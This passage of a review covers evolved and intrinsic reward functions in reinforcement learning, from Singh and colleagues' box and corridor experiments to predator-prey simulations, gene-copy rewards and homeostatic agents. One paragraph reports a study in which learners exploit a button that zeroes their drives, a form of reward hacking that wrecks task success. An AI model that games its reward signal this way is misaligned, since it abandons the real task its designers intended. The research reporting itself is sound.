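| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
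| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best functions reward both eating and opening boxes. With food throughout, a hungry learner gets 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open and a small penalty otherwise. When food arrives only at step 10,000, the learner gets a penalty at every hungry step, but the penalty is 0.01 when a box is half-open and 0.05 otherwise. Before food arrives, this is the only difference in reward that the learner can find, so it spends that time opening empty boxes. By step 10,000 it knows the way to both boxes and how to open them, and it eats at a nearly steady rate from then on. The fitness-only learner has received −0.01 at every step whatever it did, so it has to find out after step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food, and it starts slowly.

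The winning learner also runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from both. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so this is the better strategy in most arrangements. The fitness-only learner mostly stays by one box and waits for it to close. Learners with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open more often than the winner did, but they spent so much time opening boxes that they ate less.

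The small penalties for hunger also make the learner explore. All the stored numbers start close to zero, so if every hungry step is penalized a little, the actions the learner has already tried soon have lower numbers than the ones it hasn't, and it goes on to try everything. The fitness-only functions in the table have this advantage too. A function that rewards food and gives exactly zero the rest of the time lacks it, which is presumably why it did much worse than the best function.

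Singh and colleagues meant the boxes as a model of play and curiosity, and they have good evidence that real animals are born with similar drives. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Two findings count against the psychologist Clark Hull's older theory that such habits become appealing because exploring once led to relief from hunger, thirst or pain. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such link. Learned rewards also fade unless the original reward keeps following them, but the appeal of exploring lasts. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a result. Both sex and childhood play only predict reproductive success,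 though sex is more closely connected to it.

### A reward for water and a reward for novelty

An earlier experiment bears more directly on why there should be several drives. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used the same grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only food counted towards fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. They compared 3,240 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps.

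The best reward function gave a hungry learner −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The difference was a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every function that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst in this way. The penalty also had to be about the right size. With larger penalties, the learner was thirsty for less of its life, but it drank so much that it ate too little.

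The function also gave a learner that had just eaten 1.0 if it was thirsty and only 0.5 if it was not, which makes no sense as a preference. The authors disregarded these two numbers because the learner was so rarely in either state. Numbers that hardly affect behaviour can drift in a search like this, and the same could be true of evolved preferences for things that animals rarely encountered.

In this experiment, hunger and thirst are combined into one reward, from which a single learner learns one value function. The result therefore supports having many terms in one reward function, but it doesn't show any benefit from separate value functions.

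The second experiment in the 2010 paper used a smaller world and a more capable learner. Three dead-end corridors lie side by side on a 3-by-3 grid, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the learner eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The learner sees a worm only when it is on the same square. It builds a model of the world from experience and plans with it at every step, but it assumes that only what it sees now matters, so it cannot take into account which corridors it has already checked.

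Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the learner last took the same action in the same place. The second part pays for doing things it hasn't done lately. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Over lives of 10,000 steps, learners with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Learners that moved at random ate 61, and learners with a reward for worms alone ate about one. These last had kept expecting food where they had found it before, which is exactly where the new worm never is. The taste for novelty made the learner search the corridors in turn, though its model of where the worms were was as bad as ever.

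### Why the advantage depends on the learner's limits

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for food alone would have been enough for the learner in the boxes if it had unlimited time, a world that stayed the same, and a learning method sure to find the best behaviour, but its life was too short. The learner in the corridors had plenty of planning power but could not represent what it needed to know. In both cases, the extra rewards make up for limits in the learner, much as tastes make up for ignorance in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

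Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea by varying agents' limits. They distinguish the goals of an agent's designer from the goals the designer builds into the agent. Engineers normally make the two the same. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is right for an *unbounded* agent, which could behave in any possible way, but that a *bounded* agent, with restricted computing power, memory or learning, will often serve its designer better if it is given different goals. In animals, evolution takes the place of the designer.

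Sorg and colleagues went back to the corridors and let the agent see the worm, so that only its planning was limited. If an agent is rewarded only for worms, plans three steps ahead and is five steps from the worm, it finds no reward in any of its plans and chooses among them at random. They searched for the best mix of worm reward and novelty reward at every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. From depth 8 onwards, a reward for worms alone was already as good as possible, because an agent in this small world never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead. In between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, and some agents with it did as well as agents that planned two steps further with a reward for worms alone.

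Three more experiments used agents that had no limit on how far ahead they could plan but had a faulty model of the world. One reused the corridors with the worm out of sight. In another, the agent could not tell two squares inside a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model could not represent this. For the dark room and the fan, Sorg and colleagues searched over a different pair of extra rewards: one that depended on how badly the agent's predictions had been failing at that point, and one for actions it had seldom tried. The search selected a strong penalty for places where predictions failed. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

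| Agent's problem | Random movement | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Agent without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Cannot model the fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The last column is only approximate for the dark room, where it describes the best agent that walks around the room. With a reward for worms alone, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. With the better reward, it took the longer route around the room.

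The reward that the search found for the dark room also worked with the fan, yielding 78.2 worms, and the reward found for the fan did as well in the dark room as the room's own. A rounded version of the two also did well in both. An aversion to places where one's predictions keep failing seems to be fairly generally useful, much like a fear of unfamiliar ground. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary. They also designed these worlds themselves and chose the ingredients to suit each limit, leaving the search to set the weights. To partly address this, they added a standard test from other researchers, in which a learner swings a two-jointed arm until its tip is high enough. A reward for height helped at every setting except the one where the learner's picture of the arm was coarsest.

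### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

An engineer can speed up a learner without giving it new goals. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The method is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher the closer a rat is to food. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it gets an extra reward of

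γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the nest has a potential of 0, the gap in the hedge has 10, and γ is 0.9. Going from the nest to the gap earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds up to 0. If the rat got 9 for each arrival at the gap, with no penalty for leaving, she could earn more by going back and forth than by eating the berries.

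The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As the path gets longer, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. This term depends only on where the learner started, so the best behaviour is the same with or without the extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward can guarantee this in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

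Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that giving a Q-learner shaping rewards has exactly the same effect on its learning as adding Φ(*s*) to its initial Q-values. Shaping is thus equivalent to an inherited guess about what will lead to reward, and experience gradually corrects the guess.

Experience corrects an inherited guess but not a drive. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes drives useful to a limited learner. In the boxes experiment, an inherited guess that opening boxes brings food would fade over 10,000 steps of finding them empty, just before the learner needed the habit. In the corridors, the learner must keep exploring all its life, and no shaping reward can change its behaviour permanently. The drawback is that a learner with a taste for opening boxes would keep opening them even if the food never came, just as the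 rat keeps drinking saccharin.

### Searching for rewards since 2010

Trying every reward function, as Singh and colleagues did, is feasible only for tiny problems. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) returned to the world of food and water and used a genetic algorithm to evolve small programs that computed the reward. The programs did better than the best of the 3,240 functions, partly because their rewards could take any value. Adding up to four irrelevant variables slowed the search only a little. Other researchers adjusted the reward function in small steps, in whichever direction improved results. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) does this during the agent's life.

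In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to many lifetimes. Each learner inherited only the reward function, a neural network that had improved over earlier lives. In one of their worlds, the values of three objects changed from life to life. A was worth between −1 and 1, B zero or less, and C zero or more. The inherited reward discouraged learners from touching B and led them to try A and C once each, then return to whichever was better. So the aversion to B was innate, while learners chose between A and C from experience, much as Rayo and Robson's model would predict.

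Zheng and colleagues also compared inheriting rewards with inheriting behaviour. Learners that inherited a ready-made way of acting did better at first, and the strongest of these methods did better overall. But when the experimenters swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited behaviour was of little use, whereas the inherited rewards still worked. The rewards also worked for learners that could move diagonally and for learners with a different learning method. This suggests another reason for evolution to build in rewards, since a taste for sweetness stays useful as a species' legs change. The comparison with tastes is limited, however, because this reward network kept track of the learner's whole life so far and did much worse without that record.

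More recently, researchers have had language models write reward functions. *R^2E* (2026) describes Eureka as a landmark. In Eureka, a language model writes a reward function, a robot or simulated body trains on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) cites Singh, Lewis and Barto for the general idea and trains the model that proposes rewards, based on how well learners perform with them. As in Singh and colleagues' work, testing a reward still requires training a learner with it. *RF-Agent* (2026) names this repeated training as a main limitation, and *EvoNav* (2026) reduces it by first eliminating poor candidates with tests that need less computation. In all this work an outside program scores each reward function, whereas in a living population animals with better rewards leave more offspring.

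*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to the boxes experiment. Its learners solved small grid puzzles with keys and doors, and each had needs to see something new, to pick an object up, to put one down, and to open or close something. Every need started at 0.5. The strength of each drive was its weight times the square of the need, and the reward was the drop in the total strength of the four drives. In the winning reward function, picking up an object had a weight of 0.632, and one pickup reduced the need to zero. The first pickup therefore earned 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16, and later pickups in the same attempt earned nothing.

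On a puzzle not used in the search, learners with these drives averaged a 46% success rate over the whole of training. Learners rewarded only for solving the puzzle averaged 0.4%, and learners also rewarded for novelty averaged 6%. A hand-made reward that singled out the right key and the right door did better, at 77%. One unseen puzzle is weak evidence that drives found by search carry over to new tasks. On the puzzles used in the search, drives picked from 120 random candidates did about as well as those from a more sophisticated method.

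Metoyer then gave the learners a button that set all four needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gave a reward of 0.64, the most that the drives could give in one attempt. On a puzzle from the search, average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% for learners without drives. The button had not existed during the search, so the search had not selected against drives that it could satisfy. Similarly, our ancestors had no saccharin, so evolution did not select against a taste that it could satisfy. Metoyer recommends including such shortcuts in the search whenever the designer can foresee them.

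## Simulated animals that evolve their own rewards

A few researchers have let reward functions evolve in simulated worlds where agents are born, breed and die, with no outside program to score them.

The method goes back to David Ackley and Michael Littman's *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. The first network chose actions. The second scored each situation, and the first learned from those scores. The second network did not change during a creature's life. Parents therefore passed on both a way of judging situations and some initial behaviour. Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so it is hard to judge how much their results depended on the details of the simulation.

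### Food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, cut the inheritance down to two numbers. Their agents roam a flat, walled world and eat pieces of food worth 1 unit of energy each. An agent burns 0.001 units per step at rest and about three times as much at full effort. The more energy it has, the likelier it is to have a child, and the less it has, the likelier it is to die. A parent gives its child 40% of its energy and a slightly mutated copy of two reward weights:

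reward = *w*(food) × pieces eaten + 0.01 × *w*(move) × force used.

The child inherits no behaviour. Its neural network starts out random, and it has to learn to feed itself before its energy runs out.

All the weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for nearly every agent in all five runs and mostly above 4, out of a maximum of 10. Mutation alone would spread the weights in all directions, so selection must have produced this result. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in two. A negative weight saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a positive one helps newborns by rewarding them for moving before they have found any food, although it may disrupt agents that have already learned to forage.

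Selection was much less precise about things that mattered less. In a smaller world, where food was easy to find, the food weight hardly rose. When Kanagawa and Doya added a low-energy food, some agents evolved a liking for it and others a dislike. When they added a poisonous food that took energy away, its weight became positive in most runs. The agents liked normal food more and survived anyway. Evolved tastes for minor things can be wrong, like the strange reward values that Singh and colleagues found for states their learner was rarely in.

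### Prey and predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added a second species. Prey eat food as before, and one new piece appears every two steps until there are 600 pieces. Predators are 1.4 times as wide as prey and eat them by touching them with the front of their bodies. The world is a square with sides of 960 units and holds at most 450 prey and 50 predators. Both species can detect things up to 120 units away in a 120-degree arc in front of them.

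Energy works as a budget. At each step,

prey: change in energy = food eaten − cost of moving − cost of staying alive

predators: change in energy = 0.6 × energy of the prey caught − cost of moving − cost of staying alive.

Prey need 10 to 20 units of energy to survive, and a predator that catches one with 15 units gains 9. Predators burn about ten times as much energy as prey.

The chance that an agent with energy *e* gives birth at a given step is

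0.001 / (1 + exp(ζ − β*e*)),

where ζ and β determine at what energy the chance starts to climb. It is near zero for a hungry agent and levels off at one in a thousand. Prey need 20 to 30 units to reach the steep part of the curve, and predators need 240 to 260. A predator would have to catch about 27 prey to gain 240 units, even if it burned nothing. Predators therefore went through only 47 to 59 generations in a run, while prey went through 473 to 501. Any agent whose energy falls below zero dies. Until then, it runs a risk of death at every step, which grows with age and also, for prey, rises sharply below about 15 units.

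Each agent inherits four weights and learns from their sum:

reward = *w*(eat) × *n* + 0.01 × *w*(move) × *f* + 0.1 × *w*(prey) × *s*(prey) + 0.1 × *w*(predator) × *s*(predator).

Here *n* is the number of things eaten at that step and *f* is the force used, as a share of the maximum. *s*(prey) and *s*(predator) measure how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator are, from 0 for none in view to 1 for contact. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative *w*(predator) in prey "fear" and a positive *w*(prey) a "social reward".

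Suppose a prey agent has made-up reward weights of 20 for food, 5 for moving, 10 for nearby prey and −20 for nearby predators. It moves at half force, with another prey agent at a closeness of 0.5 and a predator at 0.8. After scaling, it gets 0.025 for moving, 0.5 for the other prey agent and −1.6 for the predator, a total of −1.075 per step. A piece of food would add 20, enough to offset about 18 such steps. The agent has no separate value functions for hunger and fear, so among the three arrangements, this is the one with many terms in one sum.

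Weights change at birth by a random amount, usually a fraction of a unit but occasionally much more. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps and started with 150 prey, 10 predators and weights close to zero. The two populations rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps, as real predators and prey often do.

### What evolved

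Both species evolved to find eating rewarding. Prey also evolved to like moving. Predators did too in some runs, but in others they evolved to dislike it, perhaps because they catch prey so rarely that they need to save energy.

In three of the five runs, most prey evolved fear of predators. A prey agent that narrowly escapes a predator has lost nothing else that affects its reward, so it can learn to keep away only through its inherited reward weight for predators.

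In the other two runs, most prey had a positive weight for predators and so learned that being near one was good. They had also evolved a strong social reward. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made it less necessary for each animal to avoid predators. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a child gets all four weights from a single parent. If a strong social reward helped prey survive, any other weights its first carriers had would have spread with it, including harmful ones.

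The predators in these two runs evolved almost no reward for seeing prey, unlike those in the other runs. A predator gains little from such a reward if the prey come to it. Samuelson and Swinkels's model of berries suggests something similar, since a reward in that model only has to correct the mistakes the animal would otherwise make.

In the first run, the family tree of the prey split into two lineages at around 5 million steps. One lineage was mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, tended to dislike company, was more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator came within 60 units. The fearful lineage overtook the sociable one between 8 and 9 million steps, but agents of both kinds were still being born afterward. Family trees from the other four runs also contained both attraction and fear. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the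 two strategies can coexist, and that going against the majority may sometimes be an advantage. They measured group size, isolation and turning, but not how often predators caught members of each lineage, so the idea that groups protected the prey remains a guess.

They then varied the food supply and changed the predators' hunting ability by adjusting the width of their mouths. In a last experiment, they replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. The table gives average populations and the weights that evolved in prey.

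| Condition | Runs kept | Prey | Predators | Weight for predators (or pitfalls) | Weight for company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23 | Less negative than with medium mouths | Lower |
| Medium mouths, normal food | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23 | Mostly negative in three runs, positive in two | Positive in most runs |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22 | More negative | Higher |
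| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 19 | Much as with normal food | More often negative |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25 | Mostly positive | Less often negative |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 5 of 7 | 424 | none | Positive in all five | Negative |

When predators hunted better, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. Scarce food made prey more solitary but hardly more fearful, because it also reduced the number of predators. Extra food mostly benefited the predators, and the number of prey fell slightly.

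The results for extra food are the least reliable. Kanagawa and Doya left out the eight of 13 runs that ended in extinction, and the weights that evolved in the surviving worlds may not be typical. The same problem affects a strange result for predators with large mouths, most of which evolved a negative weight for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from eating too many prey. In the run they left out, greedy predators caused the prey population to crash and then died out. But selection within a population normally favours the individual that eats more, even if its descendants suffer for it. Predators with large mouths may also have caught enough prey by bumping into them that a dislike of eating did them little harm.

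Agents lost 10 units of energy when they fell into a pit, yet they evolved a liking for pits in all five runs. Food collected around the pits, and agents had to go there to get enough to breed. Many died there, but some survived three or four falls. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolves in response to predators that move, kill and multiply. Their experiment cannot show which of these traits matters, since the pits differed from predators in all three ways and also had food around them. The result fits the argument that selection produces stubborn fear mainly of dangers that kill before an animal can learn about them.

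### Four terms chosen in advance

The main limit of both studies is that the designers chose the reward terms and evolution only set their weights. Evolution could remove a term by moving its weight to zero, or turn a like into a dislike, but it could not add a new term. For example, an agent that fell into a pit got no penalty, because its reward function had no term for losing energy. The only way to teach it caution was to make the sight of pits unpleasant, which would also have kept it away from the food near them. With a term for injury, agents might have learned to feed near the pits without falling in.

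The agents can sense their own energy, but the list of reward terms doesn't include it, so the simulations don't test the simplest alternative to many drives, a single reward for high energy. Prey with only this drive would probably forage well, but they would need some other way to avoid predators, since a predator doesn't reduce their energy until it kills them. Testing whether one drive is enough would require agents with the single reward to compete in the same world against agents with several. The simulations show that births and deaths alone can turn reward weights near zero into sensible likes and dislikes, but not that a brain needs several of them.

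*Habitats* (2026) gives evolution more freedom by making each reward function a short computer program. New versions can add or drop terms, and a program can keep track of what happened earlier in an episode. The designers still choose which facts about the environment a program can use, just as an animal's senses limit what it can like. Successful rewards also stay paired with their trained behaviour, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's newborns all learn from scratch.

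*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes simulated animals, called Ents, with a fixed list of reward terms. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each term and an expectation of how much reward it will bring. Ents that become parents adjust both according to their own experience and pass on the new values. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, and reacted appropriately to new objects. This is faster than waiting for mutations, but genes do not record a parent's experience in this way, so the method is closer to parents teaching their children what to value. Like Robson, Bailey rejects a reward for each surviving offspring because it would come too rarely to learn from.

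### Rewards for gene copies

Instead of evolving rewards, one can reward each agent for copies of its genes, as Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) did in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal reward function of Singh and colleagues stays the same only if the environment does, and Abrantes and colleagues point out that it changes when other agents are learning too. Evolved rewards would therefore always be out of date, unlike a reward for gene copies.

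They give each agent a string of genes and define the kinship of agents *i* and *j* as the share of positions at which their genes match:

*k*(*i*, *j*) = matching genes / all genes.

At every step of its life, agent *i* receives the sum of *k*(*i*, *j*) over all agents *j* that are alive, including itself. An agent that shares the world with two identical copies and one agent with half its genes gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 per step. When it dies, it gets one last reward for everything that happens to its genes afterwards:

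final reward = the sum, over all steps *t* after its death, of γ^*t* × (total kinship with the agents alive at that step).

If the three relatives in the example lived forever and γ were 0.9, the final reward would be 2.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 25. Without the final reward, an agent would get nothing after its death, so no agent would learn to die for its family. Abrantes and colleagues estimate the final reward from the Q-values of the surviving relatives, weighted by kinship, to avoid running the simulation further after each death. These Q-values are already estimates of how well the family's genes will do.

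They tested this in a grid world with five families. Agents eat one unit of food per step, have a child when they are the right age and have stored enough food, and can attack their neighbours. An agent that kills another gets half the victim's food. Agents are identical to others in their family and share nothing with agents from other families.

Behaviour changed in four stages during training. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Next they became good enough at finding food that they could breed, which brought relatives into contact more often, and killing within families peaked. Then they learned to spare their kin and lived longer than at any other stage. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed began to let younger relatives eat them. This passed their stored food to the young, so lifespans fell while the population grew. For this run, Abrantes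 and colleagues used a denser version of the reward, which speeds up training.

With the standard reward, they compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's weights and keeps the changes that improve a fitness score. Learning from gene copies led to larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES did. When they put the two best families from each method into one world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. In a harder world, agents had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take 33 values. Training also improved the survival of the founders' genes there, and the agents seem to have found mates by gathering in one part of the map when they became fertile.

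Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested a similar reward on a simpler problem. They call the share of matching genes *h*, and add to an agent's own payoff the payoffs of others:

inclusive reward of *i* = payoff of *i* + the sum, over all others *j*, of *h*(*i*, *j*) × payoff of *j*.

Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. A selfish player never does this. With the inclusive reward, helping changes an agent's total by *hb* − *c*, so it is worthwhile when *hb* > *c*. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals will help their relatives.

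Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants per gene, and let each agent learn separately how to treat each of the others. If *b* is twice *c*, an agent should help those that share at least four of its six genes, and the learned behaviour followed this rule. Without the inclusive reward, no agent helped another. The match is unsurprising, because the agents were maximising only the immediate payoff and the rule follows directly from how their reward adds up. In a second experiment, agents could not tell each other apart. They helped more when most of their contacts were with genetically identical neighbours, which fits the biological idea that animals that stay close to their birthplace can help everyone nearby without losing out.

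The formula for *h* overstates how related strangers are. With two variants per gene, two agents picked at random share half their genes on average, so an agent in this experiment would help strangers with *h* = 0.5 whenever *b* was more than twice *c*. Biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, because helping an average stranger makes one's own genes no more common relative to the rest.

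Even with perfect information, a designer has to decide what to count. Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards for future work in a richer world. The first counts each distinct set of genes once, however many agents carry it. The second gives +1 for each birth and −1 for each death, weighted by *h*. The third, which is the one Abrantes and colleagues used, counts every living agent, weighted by *h*. The second is the change in the third from one step to the next. If *C*₀, *C*₁ and so on are the weighted counts, the discounted sum of the changes is

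(*C*₁ − *C*₀) + γ(*C*₂ − *C*₁) + γ²(*C*₃ − *C*₂) + … = (1 − γ)(*C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + γ²*C*₃ + …) − *C*₀.

The right side contains the discounted sum of the counts, multiplied by a constant, and the starting count, which the agent cannot change. An agent that kept receiving credit after death would therefore behave the same under both rewards. The first reward is different because a thousand copies would be worth no more than one, except as insurance.

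### What the simulator supplies

Abrantes and colleagues write that their reward comes from outside the agent, that "it's given by God", and that it is possible only in a simulation. To calculate it, the program must read the genes of every agent in the world and count them at every step. A rat cannot read genes or know how many of her grandpups are alive in the next field. No animal could learn from the final reward, because it depends on what happens after death. The agents also received the kinship of every agent nearby, the size of their family and the number of agents in the world as direct inputs. In the experiment by Rosseau and colleagues, the agents did not see each other's genes, but the program used the genes and the other player's payoff to calculate their rewards.

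An animal can judge how closely it is related to another only from stand-ins, such as the smell of a nestmate or the memory of having grown up together. A reward for helping animals that smell like nestmates is a drive like any other. Such drives can go wrong in the same way as a taste for sweetness, for instance when a bird feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest.

The learners also had far more experience than any animal. All members of a family in the grid world shared one network throughout training, so the network kept what it learned after each agent died, and the reward did not have to teach an individual anything within one life. Agents received a reward at every step, but it was a poor measure of whether the last action was good, because it rose and fell with the births and deaths of all their relatives, including those they had never met. A network that trains on thousands of lives can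 average out this noise, but a rat that has six litters has too little experience to do so.

Kanagawa and Doya's newborns are more like the rat, since they start with random networks and have one life to learn. Neither group put such newborns, rewarded only for copies of their genes, in the same world as newborns that inherit a liking for food and a fear of predators. That would be the most direct test of whether a learner with one life needs innate drives even when the simulator gives it an exact measure of how its genes are doing.

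## One learner with several needs: single and divided agents compared

The learners in the boxes, in the corridors and in Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds each had a single value function, no matter how many terms their rewards had. But needs rise and fall, so a rat has to learn both what each place offers and how much that is worth to her at the moment. Researchers have built such learners either as a single agent, which combines its needs and learns from one reward, or as a divided agent, which has a subagent for each need.

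### Needs as distances from a set point

Both kinds of agent usually get their rewards from Clark Hull's idea that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward function. Every need has a set point, the level that suits the body best. If *h*₁ is the present level of the first need and *h*₁\* its set point, the animal's total need (Keramati and Gutkin call it "drive") is

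*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*).

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this number:

reward = *D* before − *D* after.

If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, *D* is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the rat's shortfalls. When she is short only one unit of food, *D* is 1, and a one-unit meal gives her a reward of 1. When she is short two units of food, the same meal lowers *D* from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. When she is short one unit of food and three of water, the meal lowers *D* from √82 to √81, for a reward of only about 0.06. Food is therefore more rewarding when she is hungrier and much less rewarding when she is also very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin get both effects whenever *n* > *m* > 1.

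They also prove that an animal which maximizes this reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. By the same algebra that linked a reward for births and deaths to a reward for living gene copies, the discounted total of the rewards is

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, its total need at the start, so it earns the most reward by keeping the later values of *D* small. If γ were 1, only the first and last values would affect its total reward, and an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that never went hungry. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount. Their argument holds only if the brain rewards changes in need, because a brain that penalized the need itself at every step would look after the body without discounting.

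Animals often act before they need anything, which critics could raise as an objection to Hull. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a learner can foresee a need. In an experiment they model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that could either warm itself or do nothing after the cue learned the same habit, because warming kept it closer to its set point.

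The reward has to arrive before the food changes the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates the effect of a meal from its taste. They suggest that wrong estimates help explain why animals overeat very palatable food. The animal is therefore still judging a real need by a fitness proxy. Some evidence from the brain agrees with this account. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine, a brain chemical whose response to the taste of salt depends on how much the animal needs salt.

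Set points suit hunger, thirst and warmth better than they suit fear, since a fox changes nothing inside a rat until it bites her.

### One network or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, put a single agent and a divided one into the same grid world. The grid had four resources, one near each corner, and their amounts fell off so steeply that almost nothing reached the centre, where each agent started. Each agent saw only the 3-by-3 patch of squares around it and the levels of its four needs. Each need started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and drained by 0.004 per step, so it would take 1,250 steps to fall from its set point to zero. Standing on a resource refilled one need while the other three kept draining. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

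The single agent had one neural network, which learned Q-values from Keramati and Gutkin's reward for all four needs together. The divided agent had four networks. Each saw everything the single agent saw, but got a reward only for its own need. To choose a move, the divided agent added the four Q-values for each direction and took the direction with the highest sum. Its networks were smaller so that both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. A difference in size therefore can't explain the results.

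Both agents started by moving at random, and the share of random moves gradually fell to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from one step to 10,000. The single agent did better the longer it explored. The length made hardly any difference to the divided agent, which did as well as or better than the best single agents even with a one-step phase. The divided agent also settled near its set points sooner, while the single agent overshot them at first.

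Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that the divided agent explores as a side effect of having several needs. When the water subagent prevails, the whole agent goes to the water, and the food subagent learns about a place it would never have chosen to visit. Singh and colleagues had to add a reward for novelty to get a limited learner to search its corridors. If Dulberg and colleagues are right, an animal with several separate drives does some of that searching without such a reward. Their 2022 experiment, however, measured how well the agents met their needs, not where they went.

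In a second test, they fixed the fourth need at 20, a level the networks had never encountered, from step 15,000 onward. The divided agent kept its other three needs near their set points. The single agent lost control of its other three and did not clearly recover.

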